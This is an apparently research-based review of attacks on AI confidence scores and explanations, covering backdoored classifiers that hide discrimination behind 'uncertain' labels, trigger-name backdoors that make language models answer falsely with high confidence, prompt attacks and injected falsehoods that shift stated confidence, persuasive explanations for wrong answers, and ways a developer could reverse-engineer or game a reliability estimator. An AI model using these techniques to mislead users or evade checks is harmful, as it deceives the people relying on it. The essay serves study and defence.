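*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that tampers with its own model. In its example, a lender wants to avoid serving a certain group without openly rejecting anyone. The lender lowers the model's confidence for members of that group, labels their applications "uncertain", and sends them into a slow review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals and normal accuracy.

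The researchers first prove that such a model can always exist. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let *f*(*x*) be the logits for an input *x*, and let *S* be a region defined by ranges of the input's features, such as applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600. For any feed-forward network (a simple kind of neural network), their lemma states that someone can construct another network *f*′ with

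$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) + c & \text{if } x \text{ is in } S \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *c* is any list of non-negative numbers, one for each label. The altered network matches the original exactly outside the region, so tests that miss the region reveal nothing.

Their construction becomes cumbersome for fine control, so they designed a training method called Mirage for practical use. It trains the model normally on most cases, but in the chosen region it aims for nearly even probabilities, with slightly more on the correct label. For the credit data, which have two possible outcomes, that means about 60% for the correct outcome and 40% for the other. The table shows the effect on accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across each full test set.

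| Task | Targeted cases | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.07, 0.18 |
| Estimating age from faces | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.07, 0.17 |
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.01, 0.03 |
| Predicting high income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.01, 0.02 |

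Accuracy barely changed, so a regulator who checked only accuracy would have missed the tampering. But calibration got worse, and the defence published with Mirage relies on this.

The practical attack seems less precise than the lemma. Willow trees made up 1% of the image data, and changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02, but the measured rise was about 0.12. Unless willows made up a much larger share of the test set, the training must have changed the model's confidence on other images too.

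### Raising confidence in wrong answers

Zeng's team and Rabanser's team both lowered confidence, which would make users distrust good answers. Misplaced trust would come from raising confidence in wrong answers, and the case that training can do this is partly inference. In principle, the lemma allows confidence to be raised as well as lowered. Suppose a classifier gives three labels logits of 2, 1 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the first logit raises the first label's probability to 94%. Adding 0.9 to the second and 1.8 to the third of the original logits lowers it to 37%. The classifier chooses the first label in every case, so if that label is wrong, the first change raises confidence in a wrong answer from 67% to 94%.

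This is hard to apply to chatbots for two reasons. The lemma adds the same numbers everywhere in the region, so it can raise confidence without changing answers only where the model already gives every input the same label. It also concerns simple networks and regions defined by ranges of input values, and a topic such as medicine has no such boundary in text. Rabanser and colleagues ran their experiments on images and tables of personal data and did not test language models.

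More direct evidence comes from Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, a study of verbal confidence in misleading answers. They asked models to give each answer two ratings from 0 to 1: "belief", how likely the answer is to be correct, and "commitment", how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both ratings are self-reports, so they do not prove anything about what the model internally represents as true.

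In honest answers from Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was no higher than average belief. In deceptive answers, it was higher in all eight comparisons, even though nobody had asked for false content. The gap between commitment and belief grew when the researchers requested a falsehood and told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify. On one set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen's commitment to deceptive answers was 0.44 when the researchers requested an honest-looking falsehood and 0.85 when they requested a falsehood with the highest justifiable confidence, while its belief remained below 0.08.

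Training that didn't mention confidence had a similar effect. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 scenarios with the unethical option as the target answer. On two other benchmarks, commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, while belief hardly changed. The share of deceptive answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on the other.

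That matters because answers with higher commitment seem to be more convincing. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing any ratings. In 78% of the comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher commitment. The answers may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their arguments, so the result doesn't prove that commitment itself persuaded anyone.

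Belief was a better warning sign of deception than commitment. When the two models were not asked for falsehoods, low belief separated their deceptive answers from their honest ones with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. A product that displayed belief would therefore give users some protection, but one that displayed commitment could make a deceptive answer look stronger than it was.

That protection failed in some models with backdoors. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, both with the name trigger, gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen model, neither the two ratings nor token probabilities distinguished false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, or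 about chance.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the danger that Pedapati and colleagues described, but it is not quite gaming. Gaming would raise the confidence score without changing the answers, whereas this training made right answers wrong and left their confidence high. No one measured consistency features, either. Still, a buyer would face much the same practical problem. The selected models answered at least 90% of ordinary questions correctly, so a test without the trigger would have made the product look reliable. A customer whose message mentioned a woman by name could then have received a false answer with the same confidence as a true one.

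## Changing confidence and trust through prompts and explanations

Many people who could profit from misplaced trust cannot retrain a model, but they may be able to change its prompt or the explanation shown beside its answer. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can do both, because it writes the model's standing instructions and designs the interface. A malicious browser extension could add text to a user's question without the user noticing.

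### Lowering a model's stated confidence

Attacks on confidence scores predate ChatGPT. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv published an attack on image classifiers that disrupted their uncertainty estimates without reducing their accuracy. Emde and colleagues followed in 2023 with mathematical bounds on how badly an attack could damage calibration, and Obadinma, Zhu and Guo designed attacks specifically to worsen calibration. This work concerned scores that come from a network's numerical outputs, not confidence that a model states in words.

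In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) had models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and ran smaller checks on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They then looked for small changes to the question, such as typing errors, synonyms or missing words, that roughly kept its meaning but lowered the percentage.

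The average effect was modest. Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence by 5.8 percentage points, and an attack that also swapped and removed words lowered it by 7.6. But the 7.6 average includes the many questions on which the attack failed. On the 42.5% of questions where it worked, it lowered confidence by about 18 points, and a drop from 90% to 72% could well persuade a user to look something up. GPT-4o was about as vulnerable, with average drops of 4.8 and 6.6 points in the two attacks the researchers tried on it.

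The largest fall, about 30 points, came from adding a string of words to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. One such addition can affect every user of a product. This fall occurred in a single test, with Llama 3 8B reasoning step by step. The average falls are much smaller, and the table compares them with the effect of adding random words about confidence.

| Text added to the system prompt | Llama 3 8B: fall in confidence (points) | Llama 3 8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence (points) | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
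|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Words selected to lower confidence | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| More natural text selected to lower confidence | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

Obadinma and Zhu stress that their attacks often changed the answers too, and in some tests changed every answer that had been right. The random words also changed nearly half of Llama's right answers but barely affected its average confidence, so many of the changes probably reflect a small model's sensitivity to clutter in its instructions. Even so, displayed confidence can guide a search for inputs that change an answer.

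The researchers tried paraphrasing prompts, making small random changes to them, and filtering out suspicious ones, but these standard defences did little to help. In most tests, the filters missed more than half of the successful attacks. Paraphrasing and random changes rarely undid an attack, and they also altered the model's confidence on harmless prompts. In one test on StrategyQA, paraphrasing harmless prompts raised Llama's average confidence by about 25 points, a bigger change than most of the attacks caused.

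All these attacks aimed to lower confidence. An adversary who wanted people to trust a favourite model could benefit only indirectly, perhaps by making a rival model look unsure. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks could also raise confidence but would have less room to do so. GPT-3.5 already gave an average confidence of about 95% on TruthfulQA when asked directly, so an attack could raise that average by at most about 5 points.

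The models' high starting confidence is itself a problem because it barely depends on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even after most of the question was gone. Users can therefore learn little about an answer from the confidence percentage. The models' confidence changed far more when the researchers added phrases to the prompt about how confident to be.

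### Telling a model to sound certain

An operator who wants a chatbot to seem reliable could therefore instruct it to sound certain. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tests how such instructions affect 19 confidence estimators, using trivia and school mathematics questions. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a short instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o mini, they used the automated search mentioned earlier, which was designed to reverse the usual link between confidence and correctness. The search produced a simpler instruction to present every answer as beyond dispute, whether or not it was accurate.

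The paper scores each estimator by its prediction rejection ratio, which equals 1 if discarding the least trusted answers removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. The instructions lowered the ratio for many estimators. Those based on token probabilities had the largest drops on GPT-4o mini. The ratio fell less for estimators that compare several answers than for the other kinds, which included P(True), verbal confidence and, for Llama, methods based on the model's internal activations.

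The difference makes sense if the instruction to sound certain mainly changes phrasing. A chatbot without reliable information about when a bridge opened can follow the instruction by replacing "possibly March 1921" with "definitely March 1921", which changes the token probabilities. But the instruction doesn't determine which date the chatbot gives. Its next answer may be "definitely June 1920", and an estimator that compares the two answers will still detect the disagreement.

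This is mildly reassuring for the estimator of Pedapati and colleagues, which relies almost entirely on such comparisons. Consistency was more robust even though the search used two consistency estimators, alongside one based on token probabilities, to judge which instructions were the most damaging. However, the paper measures how much worse each estimator became at ranking answers, which can happen without its scores going up, so the results don't show how much more reliable the answers would have looked to a user.

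Adding one or two typing errors to a question, or putting earlier conversation before it, affected most of the estimators only slightly, and much less than the instructions did. A buyer who tested a score only against harmless changes like these could easily mistake it for a robust one.

### False facts and rising uncertainty

An adversary can make a model settle on one wrong answer by putting that answer in the prompt. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who sees an honest user's question and adds text to it but does not change the reply. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on factual questions that the models had already answered correctly. To each question they added an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the topic, or a statement about something unrelated.

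The instruction caused the most wrong answers, on about 55% of the questions on average, compared with 43% for false statements and 26% for unrelated ones. With the instruction, only 15% of GPT-4o mini's answers remained correct. The researchers suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it more vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

Fastowski and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty from their token probabilities. They report that wrong answers given under attack tended to come with more uncertainty than right ones. A user could therefore treat a low confidence score as a warning that something had interfered with the question. But the strength of this warning depended heavily on the type of attack. The table shows results for two of the models. Accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only questions that the model had got right.

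| Text added to the question | Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA: correct | Average token probability | Phi-3.5 mini, HotpotQA: correct | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.87 |
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 75% | 0.70 | 48% | 0.77 |
| False statement about the topic | 61% | 0.88 | 31% | 0.91 |
| Unrelated statement | 82% | 0.82 | 67% | 0.87 |

When a model has to answer wrongly, its token probabilities fall, probably because it must choose among many possible wrong answers. Given a false statement, which removes the need to choose, Phi-3.5 mini got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, yet its average token probability rose slightly. A user who saw that score would have had no reason to be more suspicious.

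Consistency features might do no better against false statements, for the same reason they would miss the false web page about the bridge. Fastowski and colleagues did not measure these features.

The researchers then trained classifiers to detect attacks from three measures of uncertainty. Classifiers that each looked for one kind of attack did well, with average AUROCs of 0.95 for instructions, 0.87 for false statements and 0.89 for unrelated statements. The result for false statements is surprisingly high given how little they changed the averages, so the three measures together may contain a pattern that none of them shows alone. But a single classifier for all three kinds averaged only 0.59, which is the more realistic figure because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

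Every unattacked answer in the data was correct, so even the classifiers that did well may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers instead of interference. Such classifiers would still help someone decide whether to believe an answer, but they could lead a company to mistake its model's ordinary errors for sabotage. Fastowski and colleagues also expect that attackers could adapt by choosing text that doesn't raise uncertainty.

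A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities might also warn of an attack. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks widened this gap, which they present as a sign that the attacks made the models less honest. They did not test whether the gap could be used to detect an attack.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An adversary can make an answer more convincing without changing the answer or its score. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an adversary who cannot change the question, the model's answer or the options on the screen, but controls how the explanation supports that answer. This adversary might have tampered with the explanation settings of a hospital's decision-support tool, or might control software that rewrites a financial assistant's explanations before customers see them.

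Fan and colleagues measure the attack's success by what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_{\text{adv}}(q,s))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_{\text{benign}}(q))\bigr]$$

Here *T* is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user *u* reports on question *q* after reading an explanation *e*. The adversarial explanation has a style *s*, and 𝔼ᵤ is the average over users. In the experiment, adversarial explanations defended wrong answers and benign ones defended right answers. If people rated their trust at 4.6 for a wrong answer and 4.5 for the right answer, the gap would be +0.1. The name is slightly misleading because even a gap of zero is a bad result. If people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap would be large and negative.

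In the experiment, 205 adults from a US university and an online work platform each saw 40 exam questions, along with an AI's answer and a short explanation by Llama 3.3 70B. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The researchers had discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, as a real attacker might. Participants rated their trust in each answer and gave the main reason for their rating.

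Average trust was 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones, so participants could tell them apart, but only slightly. The paper's main finding of "nearly identical trust" comes from the 65% of ratings that participants based mainly on the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59, which was not a statistically significant difference. When participants relied mainly on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

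These figures show that a fluent explanation did little to help people recognise a wrong answer. They don't show whether, or by how much, the explanations increased trust, because no group saw the wrong answers without an explanation.

### Which explanations worked, and on whom

Fan and colleagues varied the explanations along four dimensions:

- The reasoning could, for example, go step by step, draw an analogy or describe what would have changed the answer.
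- The evidence could be citations and statistics, equations, or a general appeal to what the model had learned.
- The tone could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- The presentation could be plain text or include visual emphasis, such as highlighting or a table.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* concludes that the most dangerous explanations imitate an expert by combining authoritative evidence and a neutral tone with reasoning that suits the subject. The results are strongest for citations and statistics, which increased trust in nearly every subject. Four of the ten combinations with the largest gaps used them, and none of the ten with the smallest gaps did. The paper also refers to earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

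The case for a neutral tone is less clear. A neutral tone did better than flattery or sympathy in most subjects, but it appears in six of the ten highest-ranked combinations and six of the ten lowest. The ranking is probably unreliable, since there were 126 combinations and only about 65 ratings for each. For example, a plain rationale with equations and a neutral tone had a gap of +0.61 as ordinary text and −1.28 with visual emphasis. Visual emphasis had little effect in most subjects, so chance may well explain much of that difference.

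The questions themselves mattered a good deal, as the next table shows.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
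| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

On easy questions, people could often see that the answer was wrong regardless of the explanation. On hard questions, and in medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that authoritative language and plausible statistics are especially convincing in those subjects. The medical result is the most worrying because a patient misled about a drug has more to lose than someone who gets a history question wrong.

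Fan and colleagues describe younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. The less educated participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were hardly more trusting of the wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was similar at every education level, between 4.31 and 4.53, but trust in right answers differed. People with a master's degree trusted right answers 0.57 points more than wrong ones, compared with 0.26 points for people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma.

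Participants aged 18 to 24 rated right answers only 0.13 points higher than wrong ones, compared with 1.02 points among those aged 65 or older. Yet the 55 to 64 age group gave wrong answers the highest ratings. People who said beforehand that they somewhat trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.80 on average, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it.

Repeated exposure made people only slightly more careful. Average trust gradually fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The paper also reports that trust fell sharply after several "detected" attacks in a row. But it counts any rating of 3 or below as a detection, so the drop may only mean that some participants gave low ratings throughout.

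Fan and colleagues propose two defences, which they did not test. One is to give explanations a fixed format. The other is to check every citation and statistic against a source and label any that the system can't verify. Checking citations would remove the most consistently persuasive kind of false evidence, though an adversary could still cite a real paper that doesn't support the answer.

### From reported trust to decisions

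Fan and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to rely on each answer, but did not report any decisions. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues found only a loose link between trust and reliance, which suggested that such ratings are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Sun calls the trust questionnaire from that experiment a measure of "subjective reliance", which makes a rating sound more like an action than it is.

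Trust did affect what people checked. One participant in the study by Warren and colleagues explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that raises trust could therefore do harm by discouraging people from checking the evidence, even if it changes their ratings only slightly.

People also rely on systems they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for hallucinations and weak mathematics, but used it heavily because it was available and easy to approach. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A persuasive explanation might not change these students' behaviour much, since they would have used the answer anyway.

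In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

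The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on incorrect predictions. People in every group still followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but explanations seemed to narrow the difference.

People followed the AI no more often with the extremely persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, and they took longer to decide. The persuasive explanations contained exaggerated language, which may have put people off. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that flattery and sympathy generally earned less trust than a neutral tone. An adversary would probably do better with a sober explanation than with an exaggerated one.

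Marusich and colleagues' explanations supported whatever GPT-4o had predicted and weren't meant to deceive. When the prediction was wrong, participants read a fluent argument for a wrong answer, much as Fan and colleagues' participants did. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations can make decisions worse, although it can't show how much more effect explanations designed to mislead would have. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

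Software that reviews AI output may also be vulnerable. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge a program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote explanations of the forecasts. Across five kinds of task and 2,730 judgments, the explanations never significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The researchers wanted the judges to stand in for human readers, but the results can't establish how people would respond.

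The content of an explanation hardly seemed to affect the judges' confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct explanation for the forecast and 3.90 with one written about a different week. Both increases were small, and the increase with the mismatched explanation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the correct and mismatched explanations.

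The most harmful result came from forecasts based on corrupted data. The researchers had altered the household's past consumption so that it looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges marked 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the program had reached its forecasts, and nobody had asked for them to be persuasive, but they made bad forecasts sound reasonable. If a company used a language model to check another system's output, attaching an explanation to each result could, on these figures, halve the number of warnings it received.

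## Keeping the estimator's features private

Keeping an estimator's features private makes its score harder to game. An adversary who knows that repetition raises the score can train a model to repeat itself. Without that knowledge, the adversary has to guess and may spend money on changes that don't affect the score. For instance, making a chatbot sound more certain achieves little if the estimator only compares the dates or names in its answers. Secrecy also takes little effort, since the designer only has to stop publishing the features.

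### What a designer can hide

A designer could withhold the list of features, the weights that combine them, the threshold for a label such as "reliable", or the score itself. Each choice still leaves an adversary some way to game the estimator and deprives everyone else of useful information.

| What the designer hides | What a dishonest developer can still do | What users and researchers lose |
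|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Guess the common features, such as agreement between answers | Users can't tell what a high score rewards, and researchers can't look for errors it would miss |
| Weights | Push every feature in the favourable direction | Researchers can't reproduce the scores or see whether one feature dominates |
| Threshold | Aim for the highest possible score | Users can't tell how strict the label is, and honest developers can't tell how far they have to improve |
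| Score, leaving only a label | Submit new versions until the label changes | Users can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one, and researchers can't calculate the ECE |

Hiding the estimator's weights or threshold probably gives the least protection, because a chatbot that always repeats the same answer gets the highest possible agreement score whatever the weights and threshold are.

Hiding the feature list could protect a score built on unusual features, but it would do the most damage to research. Because the formula for semantic entropy was public, Tan and colleagues could show that the measure misses repeated errors. An estimator with secret features could have the same flaw for years without any outsider identifying the cause.

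### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

Secrecy can also backfire on the designer. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, but knows that anyone can add up to 50 points by cosmetic means such as opening extra credit cards, so it sets the cut-off at 650. If the cut-off is public, only people who start at 600 or above can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. If it is secret, an applicant with a score of 620 who thinks that is enough will do nothing, and the bank will refuse a good customer.

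Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank of this kind. It designs its rule *f* for applicants who know the rule and respond to it, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants form a guess *f̂* from other people's features and outcomes, and change their own features to satisfy the guess. The "price of opacity" is the resulting increase in the bank's error rate:

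$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

The first item in each bracket is the rule that the bank applies, and the second is the rule that applicants respond to.

Let *E* be the group of applicants whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the bank would accept everyone in *E* under a public rule and reject them under a secret one. Secrecy therefore causes an error for each qualified person in *E* and corrects one for each unqualified person. The unqualified people in *E* are all errors of the public rule, so their share of applicants cannot exceed err(*f*, *f*). It follows that

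$$\text{POP} \geq P(E) - 2\,\text{err}(f, f)$$

If *E* contains 16% of applicants and the public rule misclassifies 5% of all applicants, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 6 percentage points. When *E* is small, secrecy can lower the error rate instead.

The researchers simulated this with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, it still added about 4 points. Even a good guess can fail, because applicants make the smallest change they think will work. This leaves them close to the cut-off, where a slight mistake means rejection.

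Some AI developers are in a similar position to the bank's good customers. An accurate chatbot might answer "March 1921" one time and "the spring of 1921" the next, and lose points for low word overlap. If its developer knew about that feature, they could solve the problem by standardising the wording.

But the result applies to a designer who has already adjusted the rule for gaming. Pedapati and colleagues made no such adjustment and trained their estimator on ordinary answers. An estimator like theirs benefits as long as a developer doesn't know its features, because the developer's behaviour then stays closer to the behaviour reflected in the training data.

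### When the secret rule keeps changing

A designer might try to prevent gaming by revising the rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who arrive one at a time and know only the past rules, like students who apply to a university knowing only last year's cut-off. Each applicant responds to a weighted average of the past rules, in which a rule's weight shrinks by a factor γ each round.

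Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9. If the designer corrects a flaw in the rule after many rounds, applicants still give the old rules 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the weight seven rounds later, so many people may still be responding to the flaw.

The number of mistakes can also be multiplied by the number of starting points from which an applicant could reach the same features. When an applicant misjudges the rule, changes their features and is still rejected, the designer sees only the new features, which makes it harder to work out how to correct the rule.

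A platform that changed its estimator every month could have the same trouble with honest developers, who would keep adapting to last month's version. But these bounds describe the worst case for a designer who doesn't randomise, so they don't predict how many mistakes a real platform would make. They also assume that some available rule would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it. No rule based only on agreement can do that if a developer can produce perfect agreement on both right and wrong answers.

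### When a hint works better than silence

A designer can also disclose part of a rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people start with beliefs about which rule is in use. The designer may narrow those beliefs by publishing a list of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a lender could reveal that it ignores collateral, or name the most important features in its rule without giving their weights.

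One of their examples can be rescaled to an exam out of 100. Students' natural marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 95 or more are qualified. Cramming can add marks without adding knowledge. Each student would cram for up to 50 extra marks to be certain of passing, or up to 5 to raise their chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

The best public pass mark is 100, but everyone on 50 or more will cram enough to reach it, so 45% of students pass who shouldn't. Suppose instead that students think there is a 90% chance that the pass mark is 90 and a 10% chance that it is 100. A student on 92 would need 8 more marks to be certain of passing, which is more effort than the extra 10% chance is worth, so they don't cram and they fail. A student on 96 needs only 4 more, so they make the effort and pass, and every pass or fail decision is correct.

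Saying nothing can work slightly worse than giving such a hint. Suppose students had started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the pass mark was 50, a 45% chance that it was 90 and a 5% chance that it was 100. For a student already above 90, reaching 100 would then raise the chance of passing by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 marks of cramming.

| What the examiner reveals | Who passes | Correct decisions |
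|---|---|---|
| The pass mark is 100 | Everyone who starts on 50 or more | 55% |
| The pass mark is either 90 or 100 | Everyone who starts on 95 or more | 100% |
| Nothing | Everyone who starts on 97.5 or more | 97.5% |

The hint works because qualified students are closer to the pass mark and need less effort to reach it. Correct answers have no similar advantage when a developer games a confidence score, because a chatbot can store and repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one. The hint also depends on students believing something mostly false and having only one attempt, whereas a developer who fails to earn a label can change the chatbot and try again.

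In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the designer choose the real rule and the published list together, within limits set by a regulator. In their model, people make an effort only if it will satisfy every rule on the list. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with a public rule, 94.5% with two possible rules on the list, and 99.2% with three.

Accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate level of ambiguity. The kind of ambiguity also mattered. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the threshold has the same effect as making gaming harder. This can discourage gaming, but it can never raise accuracy above what the best rule would achieve if nobody gamed. Hiding which of several rules applies can sometimes raise accuracy above that level.

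Their assumption about caution suits an AI company less well than a job applicant who has weeks to prepare for one interview, because a failed attempt to raise a score may use only a little of the company's computing time.

### How a developer could discover the features

People can pool what they learn about a secret rule. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated this with records of credit card transactions. Simulated applicants knew which rules the designer might be using. The real rule classified them one by one, and they shared their results, 5% of which were wrong. At first, hiding the rule worked at least as well as any alternative tested. Within 100 shared results, accuracy had fallen to what it would have been if everyone had known the rule.

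An AI developer could collect 100 results alone in an afternoon. The simulated applicants started with a list of candidate features, but most developers would too, since researchers have published the common ones. The finding about shared results is probably the part of this theory that best fits a company gaming a confidence score.

If the platform returns precise scores, simple algebra can recover the weights. A logistic regression score *p* satisfies

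$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

so every score gives one linear equation. Take the invented formula from the bridge example, with similarity *s* and number of meanings *k*, and suppose that a developer knows these two features but not their weights. Three sets of five answers are enough.

| Five answers | *s* | *k* | Score | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 1 | 0.953 | 3.0 |
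| Four the same, one with no words in common | 0.6 | 2 | 0.599 | 0.4 |
| The original bridge dates | 0.4 | 3 | 0.198 | −1.4 |

The only solution is a weight of 4 on similarity, a weight of −1 on meanings and a constant of 0. The full estimator of Pedapati and colleagues has 11 weights and a constant, so the developer could solve for them with 12 suitable scores if the features could be measured exactly. In practice the developer would need more scores, because the estimator's random draws add noise.

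Rounding the scores would slow this down, and showing only a label would slow it further. But a developer who could set the level of agreement at will could still find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 in about seven attempts, by halving the range each time. The platform could limit how often anyone can request a score, but that would also hamper honest researchers.

A developer may not need to query the secret estimator, because anyone can build a substitute from published work and practise on that. The substitute can be close, since estimators trained on one model's answers also worked well on another's. Pedapati and colleagues did not test whether a change that raises one estimator's score also raises another's, but two estimators that both reward agreement would very likely both reward repetition.

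Keeping an estimator's features private does not prevent gaming when a company calculates confidence scores for its own chatbot, because the company chose the features. Secrecy then shields the company from critics without protecting users. The case for secrecy therefore applies only to estimators run by someone independent, such as a purchasing platform or a testing firm.

### Choosing features at random

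A designer can publish every possible check and still keep a developer uncertain about which one will be used by choosing it at random. Suppose a platform's "reliable" label is worth $100,000 to a developer. The platform has two checks, one for whether a chatbot's answers agree with each other and one for whether they agree with another company's model. It picks one at random after the developer submits a final version.

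If the label is worth $100,000 and faking either check costs $60,000, a developer who knew which check was coming would make $40,000 by faking it. When the check is chosen at random, faking one brings in $50,000 on average, for an average loss of $10,000. Faking both guarantees the label but costs $120,000, for a loss of $20,000, so the developer does better by not cheating.

| Cost of faking one check | Best profit if the developer knows the check | Best profit from a random draw, if each check needs its own trick | Best profit from a random draw, if one trick fakes both |
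|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 (fakes both) | $70,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | None | $40,000 |
| $120,000 | None | None | None |

Randomness deters cheating here only when faking a check costs between $50,000 and $100,000. If it costs less, the developer fakes both checks, and if it costs more, the developer wouldn't cheat even without randomness. The last column shows a more serious problem for existing estimators. Drawing at random from the ten consistency features would achieve very little, because one trick raises them all.

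The estimator therefore needs different kinds of checks. Pedapati and colleagues suggest adding features based on related questions, which the estimator would send to the chatbot separately and then again alongside the original answer. For the bridge, one question might be which mayor attended the opening. Repeating a stored date would not help a chatbot pass this check, but a chatbot whose false answers were consistent with one another could still pass.

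Geary and Gouk analyse this approach in general. In their model, the designer publishes a mixture of rules and draws one rule at random for each decision. They prove that the best mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture with one member. On three real datasets with simulated gaming, an equal mixture of two decision trees improved accuracy by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points. As in the example, it helped only when gaming was moderately difficult. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

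Unlike secrecy, the mixture remained effective when people shared their results, because they could learn which two trees the designer was using but not which one it would draw next.

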